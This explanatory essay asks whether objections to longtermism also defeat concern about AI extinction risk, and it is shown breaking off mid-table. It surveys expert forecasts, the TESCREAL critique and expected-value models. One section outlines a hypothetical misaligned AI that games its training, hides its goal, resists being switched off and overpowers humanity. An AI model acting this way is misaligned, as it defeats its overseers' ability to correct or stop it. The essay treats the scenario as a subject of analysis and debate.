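# Do critiques of longtermism undermine concern about AI extinction risk?

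## Longtermism, AI extinction risk and the disputed link between them

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many longtermists also warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. Because the same people often hold both views, a refutation of one can look like a refutation of the other. Suppose a critic argues, correctly, that nobody owes anything to people who may never be born, and that a philosophy is mistaken if it ranks trillions of hypothetical lives above a living child with malaria. The critic then concludes that governments can ignore warnings about AI extinction, reasoning that the warnings came from longtermists and are therefore refuted along with longtermism.

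This critic is invented, but some real disputes are similar. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington State public-affairs broadcaster TVW, reports the complaint that doomsday scenarios distract attention from AI's immediate effects and could lead to rules that favour the largest technology companies. Someone can make that complaint without having any opinion on longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link longtermism more closely to concern about AI extinction. They place longtermism among seven ideologies, which they call TESCREAL, that they say drive the pursuit of human-level AI.

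### The argument from future numbers

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important decisions. Weaker forms of longtermism treat the far future as a key priority, but not necessarily the top one.

Both versions draw on the sheer size of the future. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, find the same pattern of reasoning in all the recent defences of longtermism that they survey. In outline it goes:

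1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, so the people who could yet live vastly outnumber the people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least $10^{32}$ human lives of a century each.
2. Every good life adds to the value of the world, whenever it takes place, and the value of the world is the sum of what all the lives contribute.
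3. So even a very small change in the chance that those future lives come about outweighs almost anything that affects only the people alive today.

Some arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on its first step. Suppose a measure lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion billion, or $10^{-18}$. On Bostrom's figure, the expected gain is $10^{32} \times 10^{-18} = 10^{14}$ lives, a hundred trillion, which is about 12,000 times the present world population of 8.3 billion. Almost any reduction in probability would therefore produce a huge expected gain, which also makes people suspicious of the argument. Shulman and Thornley complain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it "overshoots", since a government that followed it would impose extreme burdens on its living citizens for minuscule reductions in risk.

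The second step depends on contestable ethical claims. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this with ten billion people, each at a welfare level of 1. One option raises all of them to 2. Another leaves them as they are and adds new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian, who sums welfare, prefers the second option if it adds more than about 6.7 billion people. An average utilitarian prefers the first, because the mean under the second stays below 1.5 however many people are added.

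Tarsney and Thomas think that refusing to add lives up may not be enough to escape the argument. Average utilitarianism has to average welfare over everyone, including the people and animals who exist whatever we choose, most of whom are already dead. When that background population is very large, each new life shifts the average by roughly the same tiny amount, so average utilitarianism approximates a theory that adds up how far each new life's welfare exceeds the background average. They prove this for the limiting case and argue, more tentatively, that the real background population is large enough for the result to matter in practice.

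Person-affecting views reject the second step for a different reason. They hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so never being born harms no one. Someone with this view can still object to burying leaky nuclear waste under a town whose future residents will be born regardless. But if humanity goes extinct, the 8.3 billion deaths count in full and the $10^{32}$ missing lives count for nothing, because the people who would have lived them will never exist. Shulman and Thornley observe that many people reject the premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Torres calls the two sides of this disagreement the equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, and the further-loss view, on which humanity's absence afterwards is an additional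 loss.

### Extinction risk and existential risk

Writers on AI often use "extinction risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably. Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies. Existential risk is the probability of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and extinction is one such event. If an AI system took permanent control of the world but kept people alive as its dependants, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. A war that killed five billion people would be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt, even many thousands of years later. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5% and the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand, which is fifty times lower.

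Extinction in the strict sense is also hard to bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that civilisation could collapse without humanity going extinct, because people live in scattered places, some of them depend little on modern infrastructure, and a process that wrecked every global institution would still need another way to reach the survivors.

The word "existential" also implies a view of the future, since it is defined in terms of humanity's long-term potential. Someone who thinks that unborn people have no claims on us may care little about that potential and still have every ordinary reason to mind dying. "Long-term" in the definition refers to the potential at stake, not to when the danger arrives, so a catastrophe in 2030 could be existential.

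### The feared mechanism

The usual account starts from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher, but the scoring can reward the wrong thing. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the model still headed right. Mistakes like this do little harm while people can switch the system off. A much more capable system could work out that being switched off would hinder its goal, perform well in training, and conceal that goal until AI systems were collectively strong enough to defeat any human response. The danger is greatest with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025)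 quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes us out in pursuit of something else. It also quotes Bostrom, who explains that this could happen because human beings are made of useful resources and depend on many more.

The final stage, from control to everyone's death, is the least worked out. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent system might trick somebody into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that biological work depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and that one misplaced piece makes the whole thing fail. His objection lowers the probability of extinction by this route. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI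 Now Institute objects that a prediction must be open to disproof to count as science, which is a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of that probability.

### What probability experts give it

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Researchers answered its fourth survey in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, the median answer to the question about the worst outcomes was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

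That question covers more than extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), whose researchers asked 241 language models the same question, quotes its wording as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People often leave out the second half when they repeat the result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". A consistent respondent can't rate extinction as more likely than extinction or disempowerment, so the median for extinction alone is at most 10%, and the survey doesn't show how far below that it is.

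The sample also has problems. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the 2023 round because many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many researchers who share his view also decline, the median is too high. The shortage of researchers from frontier companies might make it too low.

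The Forecasting Research Institute also collects forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the forecast event as a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article of September 2026, gives the medians from late spring. The experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the superforecasters' were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. Both groups roughly doubled their figures when they assumed rapid AI progress. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so these figures are also upper limits on the probability of extinction. They are consistent with the AI Impacts median of 10% if much of that median represents worlds in which people lose power and survive,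 but it is at least as likely that the AI Impacts respondents and the panel simply disagree.

Some people inside the industry give much higher numbers. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was speaking for himself and considers the risk from present models low. His figure is more than five times the panel's median expert estimate for a far milder catastrophe by 2050. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence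 Could Kill Humans*).

Individual estimates span almost the entire possible range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people mean different things by "doom". Such lists are rough. This one has Hinton at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* has him at 50%. Part of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the field's core concepts. This is a reason not to treat the median estimate among AI researchers as the median among people who have studied the question, but it doesn't show whether further study should raise or lower the estimates.

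### The disputed inference

All these figures are forecasts, and no count of future lives enters into them. Keep that in mind when reading the imagined critic's reasoning, which comes to this:

1. If longtermism is true, AI extinction risk matters.
2. Longtermism is false.
3. Therefore AI extinction risk does not matter.

If "matters" means "deserves major action", the first premise is plausible, given how many people could live in the future and a probability of extinction that is not negligible. But even if the second premise is also true, the conclusion does not follow. Longtermism could be false and AI extinction risk could still deserve major action, because eight billion living people might die. This mistake is called denying the antecedent. It is like arguing that because hospitals need fire exits, a cinema does not need them, since it is not a hospital. Some people reject longtermism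 but still think AI extinction risk deserves major action. Shulman and Thornley think governments should do much more about catastrophic risks "even if future generations do not matter at all".

The most direct way for the critic to repair the argument is to replace the first premise with the stronger claim that AI extinction risk matters *only if* longtermism is true. The conclusion then follows, but the critic would have to show why no other reason for concern is enough, not even the deaths of everyone now alive. Perhaps the probability of extinction is too low to justify much effort if future people are not counted, or perhaps the available precautions would do living people more harm than good.

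Alternatively, the critic can leave that premise alone and argue that their objection to longtermism also defeats concern about AI extinction risk. The plausibility of this argument depends on the objection. The view that unborn people have no claims on us does not obviously weaken the case for protecting people already alive. The view that we should not act on speculative probabilities might apply much more widely, including to AI risk. But then the critic could have made that objection to AI risk directly, without discussing longtermism.

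A critic could also try to repair the argument with a claim about evidence. The critic might hold that people believe the high probabilities only because they spent time among longtermists, or wanted a cause to match the size of longtermist ambitions, and that their forecasts deserve less trust once longtermism is rejected. If that were true, the probabilities would lose some of their support. The danger could still be real, however, so the conclusion as written would still not follow.

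The success of a critique also depends on how strong a conclusion the critic wants. Refuting strong longtermism does not refute longtermism, which holds only that the far future is one key priority among others. But the claim that AI extinction risk matters trillions of times more than poverty and disease rests almost entirely on counting future lives, so a critic who has rebutted the appeal to those lives needs little further argument against it.

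## The view that AI extinction fears rest on longtermism

Gebru and Torres gave this view its best-known form in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. The paper is mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the ambition to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that this movement harms marginalised groups and concentrates power while its members talk of safety and benefiting humanity.

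TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between Gebru and Torres, Torres calls transhumanism, the project of radically enhancing human beings through technology, the backbone of the bundle. Torres calls longtermism its brain, because longtermism joins the other themes into a single account of what the future should be. Torres, who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it, explains that this account leads to AI because whether future people ever exist depends on how AGI turns out. One estimate puts the number of possible future people at $10^{58}$, which dwarfs the 1.3 billion people now in multidimensional poverty. Gebru adds that the reasoning suits billionaires, since it gives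 them the task of saving humanity and not of giving away their wealth or treating their workers better.

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch objects mainly to how longtermists calculate risk. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future generations gives an expected loss that outweighs any wrong done to people today. The calculation looks neutral but favours utilitarian ethics, because deaths are easier to count than dignity or justice. Their criticism is of strong longtermism, and they accept the simpler claim that future people matter.

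In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded to a May 2023 statement in which leading AI researchers called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They compare the appeal to future generations with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite concern. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) describes longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism, whose affiliated groups came to direct more than $400 million a year. Her April 2026 talk was titled *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*.

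These critics make four claims that are worth separating:

1. Fear of AI extinction began among longtermists.
2. Its central concept, existential risk, refers to the loss of humanity's potential.
3. The probabilities come from a community with a stake in them.
4. The fear draws attention and money away from present harms, and it helps the companies that build the technology.

Someone can accept any of these without the others. Only the claim about probabilities bears directly on how likely extinction is.

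### Where the fear began

The first claim is roughly right as history. The Taipei Times (2023) traces longtermism to Bostrom's work on existential risk and transhumanism in the 1990s and 2000s. Torres dates the word "longtermism" to 2017 and says that people who worked on existential risk before then were already longtermists in all but name. Some of the ideas are older. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) credits the mathematician Irving John Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Good published the idea in 1965. But Torres remembers that years ago, longtermists struggled to get scientists like Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, to take superintelligence seriously.

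Bengio and Hinton both now warn about AI extinction risk, but Gebru says neither used to belong to the bundle. She attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and connects Hinton's to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She compares the movement to a secular religion and wonders whether scientists join it to feel important. Perhaps some do, but if longtermists persuaded people who were not longtermists, they presumably used arguments about what machines might do, and those arguments can be judged without deciding how much future generations matter.

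Gebru also tells an anecdote that supports the critics better than the general history does. More than ten years ago, an acquaintance returned from an effective altruism conference and told her that AI was the most important thing to work on. Even if the chance of a superintelligence exterminating us was a decimal point followed by a long row of zeros, the acquaintance said, so many people could live in the future that stopping it came first. For someone who believes the chance is that small, the fear does rest on longtermism. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss among the 8.3 billion people alive today is about eight lives, too few to justify changing careers. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 83 million lives, and the argument no longer depends on counting future generations.

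The case for longtermism can also depend on AI risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists, when pressed to specify the existential risks we face, name AI as the leading one this century. Doubts about AI risk would therefore weaken the case for longtermism.

### A concept defined by lost potential

According to Torres, Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined it in terms of transhumanism, and a year later he widened the definition to include explicitly utilitarian considerations. The definition affects how people rank disasters. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The Taipei Times reports that when someone asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, how many people could die to stop it,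 he replied that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population". He later deleted the message. Nobody whose concern was for people now alive would accept so many deaths. These judgements depend on the value of humanity's potential, so they lose their basis if unborn people have no claims on us.

The fear of extinction doesn't depend on the concept, however. The statement of May 2023 used the word "extinction" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction, because that is mostly what the public debate is about. They then lay out the usual account of how a misaligned AI would escape human control, and no step of it mentions future generations or the value of humanity's potential. Changing the definition doesn't make that account stronger or weaker.

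### Who supplies the probabilities

Loi and colleagues complain that figures for AI risk now appear in philosophers' writings, "seemingly in the service of concrete agenda-setting goals". They also object that expert surveys collect personal judgements, whereas expected-value calculations ideally use frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin flips.

We can't learn what a superintelligence would do by finding out who first worried about it, so the origin of the worry doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Concluding that it does would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. Suppose a manufacturer of fire doors pays for a study which finds that a rival's doors burn. The manufacturer's motive is a good reason to read the study closely, but it doesn't affect whether the doors burn.

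A debunking argument is more careful, because it attacks the evidence for a belief and not the belief itself. Suppose that effective altruists would warn of AI extinction whether or not the danger was real, because their friends believe in it and their grants depend on it. Their warnings would then be no evidence of danger. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener who thinks the danger has a 5% chance of being real hears a warning from someone who, the listener believes, is three times as likely to give it if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the listener's odds go from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of about 14%. If the listener then learns that the person would have given the warning anyway, the probability goes back to 5%. It doesn't go to zero, because learning that the warning was unreliable isn't evidence that there is no danger.

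A shared origin matters even if every witness is honest. If three people reached their views independently, and each is as reliable as the first, their warnings multiply the odds by 27 and should raise the listener's estimate to about 59%. If all three simply adopted the view from the same teacher, they count as one witness, and the estimate should stay at 14%. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which applies the TESCREAL thesis to the present AI safety movement, takes up a description of that movement as a community with shared commitments and methods and overlapping funding networks. If that is accurate, a hundred alarmed people from inside it count as far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

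This part of the TESCREAL thesis survives the charge of fallacy, but it applies to testimony rather than to arguments, which a listener can check. A reader doesn't have to trust whoever raised the question to consider whether a system with a badly specified goal would resist correction. But that argument doesn't give a probability. A reader who wants to know whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% has to rely partly on somebody's judgement, so the critics' suspicion is a stronger objection to the estimates than to the reasoning.

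It is harder to say how far to discount the estimates. Torres divides the TESCREAL community into accelerationists and doomers, who share a vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. If this is right, the ideology alone can't explain high estimates, since accelerationists share it and give low ones. It might still lead both camps to assume that superintelligence is coming, and outsiders have reason to scrutinize that assumption. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes the bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative at all.

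The AI Impacts survey, with its median of 10%, is some evidence from outside the community, because it invited researchers based on where they had published, not their views about the future. But the survey can't settle the matter, because Dietterich complained that the earlier questions had an "AI-doomer" slant. A better test would compare the estimates of longtermists and non-longtermists with the same technical knowledge.

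Having a stake in the outcome can also lower people's estimates of risk. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 because cold weather had damaged its rubber seals. Engineers at the company that supplied the boosters had warned against launching, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management, which had the most to gain from the launch, said that it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. In the AI debate, Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, among the people who called for attention to current problems instead of speculative ones. Meta builds AI and would rather avoid regulation, so anyone who discounts a safety researcher's warning because of the researcher's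 funding should also discount Clegg's reassurance.

Price also answers the objection that these probabilities are subjective, pointing out that there were no large statistical trials of the *Challenger* in freezing weather either. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, and have nothing better to use when they can't avoid a decision. This seems right, but it justifies only using the estimates, not the confidence with which some people quote them.

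### The distraction argument

The most common complaint about fears of AI extinction is that they distract people from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and suggested that such talk benefited technology firms. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru says that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his own. She also mentions Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs for OpenAI, one of whom said he lost his family because of the mental state that five months of the work had left him in.

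Richards and colleagues give the most careful argument for expecting extinction fears to distract from other problems. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and regulators and researchers can work on only so many problems. Measures against a rogue superintelligence can also interfere with other measures. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense if the aim is to stop a system from escaping human control, but it could make the industry less transparent and entrench monopolies. Similarly, Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias and toxic material from training data helps with present harms but is ineffective under some models of existential risk.

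They nevertheless find the argument "largely unsupported". In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, it allows companies to frame public debate around the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They test each effect against events of 2023 and 2024. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives were prominent in policy discussions long before AI, and the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down. When Google's Gemini model produced biased images, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. California's governor signed bills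 on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Searches for AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations had held steady or grown.

These observations refute the claim that attention to present harms disappeared. They don't quite refute the distraction argument, because AI as a whole became far more prominent in those years, and interest in its present harms might have grown even faster without the extinction debate. A handful of cases can't show what would have happened otherwise, so researchers have since turned to experiments. Uuk, the paper's second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the choice of cases. The critics also lack evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Loi and colleagues report that the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment, and that its fellowship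 programme placed a fellow with one of the four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on algorithmic discrimination rather than, say, malaria.

In his reply to *Nature*, Price argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and he suggested this as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could kill everyone. He argued that *Nature* had nothing like the expertise needed to show that the risk was below any such limit, and that it had attacked the scientists' motives, as organisations often do when people bring unwelcome warnings. He wanted decision-makers to disregard attacks on motive unless they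 bear on the credibility of the advice, which is the same distinction as that between the genetic fallacy and a debunking argument.

Price used to direct academic work at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was not neutral in this dispute. But his principle doesn't depend on longtermism. He compares the seven people who died on the *Challenger* with the eight billion now living and mentions the future of the biosphere only in passing. The principle sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously but doesn't determine what share of a budget the risk should get. It therefore counts against *Nature*'s dismissal much more than against the view that extinction deserves some research but most of the money should go elsewhere.

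Talking about the danger of extinction from AI may have the drawback of distracting people from other problems, but that isn't evidence about how great the danger is.

### Support for building the technology

Gebru's history of the AI companies is harder to answer than the complaint about attention. The billionaires Elon Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind, whose goal was to create AGI. After Google bought it, people alarmed about who would control AGI founded OpenAI. People who thought OpenAI had strayed from its purpose then left to found Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars from donors linked to effective altruism. In 2023 Musk signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and soon afterwards he announced his own AI company. Each time, people who said that AGI might destroy humanity decided that they should build it first. Swoboda and colleagues' point about ChatGPT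 doesn't apply to most of this history, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all predate ChatGPT.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) finds a similar pattern in the industry's rhetoric, which presents building AGI as an ethical obligation in response to alleged existential risks. It also cites the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down would cause deaths and amount to "a form of murder", and it describes that claim as longtermist. But the deaths Andreessen lists come from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so someone who cared only about people alive today could make the same argument.

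If Gebru is right, people who fear extinction have helped to bring the danger closer. That gives them a strong reason to stop supporting the companies, but no reason to stop being afraid. In their *First Monday* abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces in part, Gebru and Torres argue that an undefined system like AGI, unlike a system with a specific application, "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They mean this as a reason to build something else, but it also supports the case against building superintelligence.

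### Denying the risk and denying its priority

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts sceptics' reasons into different kinds. Some regard AI doom as speculation to which no one can meaningfully assign a probability. Others think that nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pathogens are more credible threats, or that the danger is too distant for present action to help.

Gebru and Mohamed El Louadi both come close to rejecting the risk altogether. Gebru tells her audience not to "buy into this super intelligence hype". In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) regards the existential-risk thesis as mainly an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power, and thinks that a speculative bubble has inflated it. Torres, by contrast, rejects longtermism but has their own account of why extinction would be terrible. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl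 and Heil (2025) make a claim about priorities, arguing that attention should move from the worst possible consequences to the ways in which AI is embedded in society.

Richards and colleagues also dispute the priority, but because they think extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely". They still call it "not an impossibility" and say that research on it should continue. They think humanity would pass several checkpoints first, such as the full automation of mining, power and chip production, and could intervene at each. They compare the risk to an asteroid strike, which could also wipe us out and on which we spend little. They also infer that most AI researchers must think extinction a distant prospect, since most would not want to shut down all AI research. The AI Impacts median of 10% makes that inference doubtful, because people evidently can keep working in a field they consider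 this dangerous.

Richards and colleagues expect work on present problems to reduce the extinction risk as well. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so correcting those failings would make special work on superintelligence largely unnecessary. They reply that we may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Richards and colleagues must therefore rely on their low estimate of the extinction risk. If that estimate is right, even someone who wants to protect future generations can postpone work on the risk, unless that person accepts Pascal's wager. But refuting longtermism would not be enough to support Richards and colleagues' conclusion if their estimate is wrong.

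AlgorithmWatch's position is less clear. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously and object only to letting AGI crowd out everything else, but they don't say how probable they think extinction is. They would object to my kind of calculation whether it counted the living or the unborn, because they hold that a benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. But the right to life is a basic right, so someone who starts from rights also has grounds to object when a company exposes everyone to even a 1% chance of being killed.

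## Which objections to longtermism also apply to AI extinction risk

To see which objections carry over, it helps to split the harm into parts. Let $p$ be the probability that AI causes human extinction, $D$ the loss to the people it would kill, and $F$ the loss of all the lives that would otherwise have come later. The expected loss is

$$p \times (D + F).$$

For a longtermist, $F$ is by far the larger part. Bostrom describes a scenario he considers conservative, in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that this amounts to $10^{16}$ lives of a century each, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

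Someone who thinks that unborn people have no claims on us sets $F$ to zero. If $p$ is 1% and we round the world's population to 8 billion, the expected loss is then 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million deaths. This figure is a probability-weighted average of two outcomes, since either everyone dies or nobody does. A measure that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation.

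$D$ also depends on timing. If extinction came in 2100, most of today's adults would already have died of other causes, so the calculation applies better to dangers in the next few decades than to later ones.

### Objections to the value of future lives

The person-affecting view removes $F$ but not $D$, because everyone counted in $D$ already exists. Discounting has nearly the same effect. Economists often give benefits less weight the further in the future they are, and some philosophers do this even for people's welfare. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today, while a death ten years from now still counts for about 90% of a death today. Neither objection gives someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade much reason to be less concerned.

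Thorstad has another way to lower $F$, and it doesn't require longtermists to change their ethics. In *High risk, low reward*, which appeared in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, he grants that every future life counts and asks how many there will be if the danger persists. Suppose each century of human existence has the same value $v$ and carries the same risk of extinction $r$. The chance of surviving $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$, and the expected value of the future is

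$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

The future is worth nearly a thousand centuries if $r$ is 0.1%, but only four if $r$ is 20%, which is close to many longtermists' own estimates for this century. If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for a hundred years, four centuries contain 32 billion lives. $F$ is then about four times $D$, compared with more than a million times $D$ in Bostrom's scenario.

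The model also implies that cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth $fv$, whatever the initial risk, so going from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as going from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more of it, but the future that the cut protects is correspondingly shorter, and the two effects cancel. On this model, a high level of risk therefore adds nothing to the case for urgency, although longtermists often cite it as a reason.

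Nothing cancels for people alive now, because $D$ doesn't depend on what happens in later centuries. If the danger is close, halving a 20% risk saves 800 million of them in expectation, and halving a 2% risk saves 80 million. Thorstad's objection to $F$ is therefore strongest when the risk is high, but so is the case based on living people. He writes that some precautions may be cost-effective enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and that his arguments do little to challenge them.

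### Cumulative and background risk

*Three mistakes* applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The multiplication is correct, since $10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^8$. But those $10^{16}$ lives would be spread over ten million centuries, and humanity would have to survive all of them. Even a $10^{-8}$ chance of lasting that long requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. The seemingly tiny improvement therefore requires an enormous reduction in risk, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

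Thorstad also complains that estimates for a single danger tend to ignore other dangers. His example is a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion on biosecurity lowers the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Their most favourable model gives a cost of between $0.125 and $5 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad sets the total existential risk at 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because other catastrophes would kill many of the people counted in the original estimate or prevent them from being born. By comparison, good global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

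The same correction applies to AI, but it matters far more for $F$ than for $D$. A background risk of 20% per century cuts the expected future from millions of centuries to four, but it shortens the expected remaining life of someone with forty years left by only about 4%.

### The time of perils

Longtermists can restore $F$ by changing the model. If each century is worth more than the last, the future becomes more valuable, but not by enough to help someone who thinks the risk is high. *High risk, low reward* considers a 10% cut in this century's risk when the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries. The cut is worth 4.5 times the present century if the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 times if the risk is 0.2%. If value stays constant and the risk is 20%, even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

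Assuming that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low helps much more. Writers on existential risk call this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table gives Thorstad's values for a 10% cut in this century's risk, in multiples of the present century's value, if the risk is 20% per century until the perilous period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
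|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

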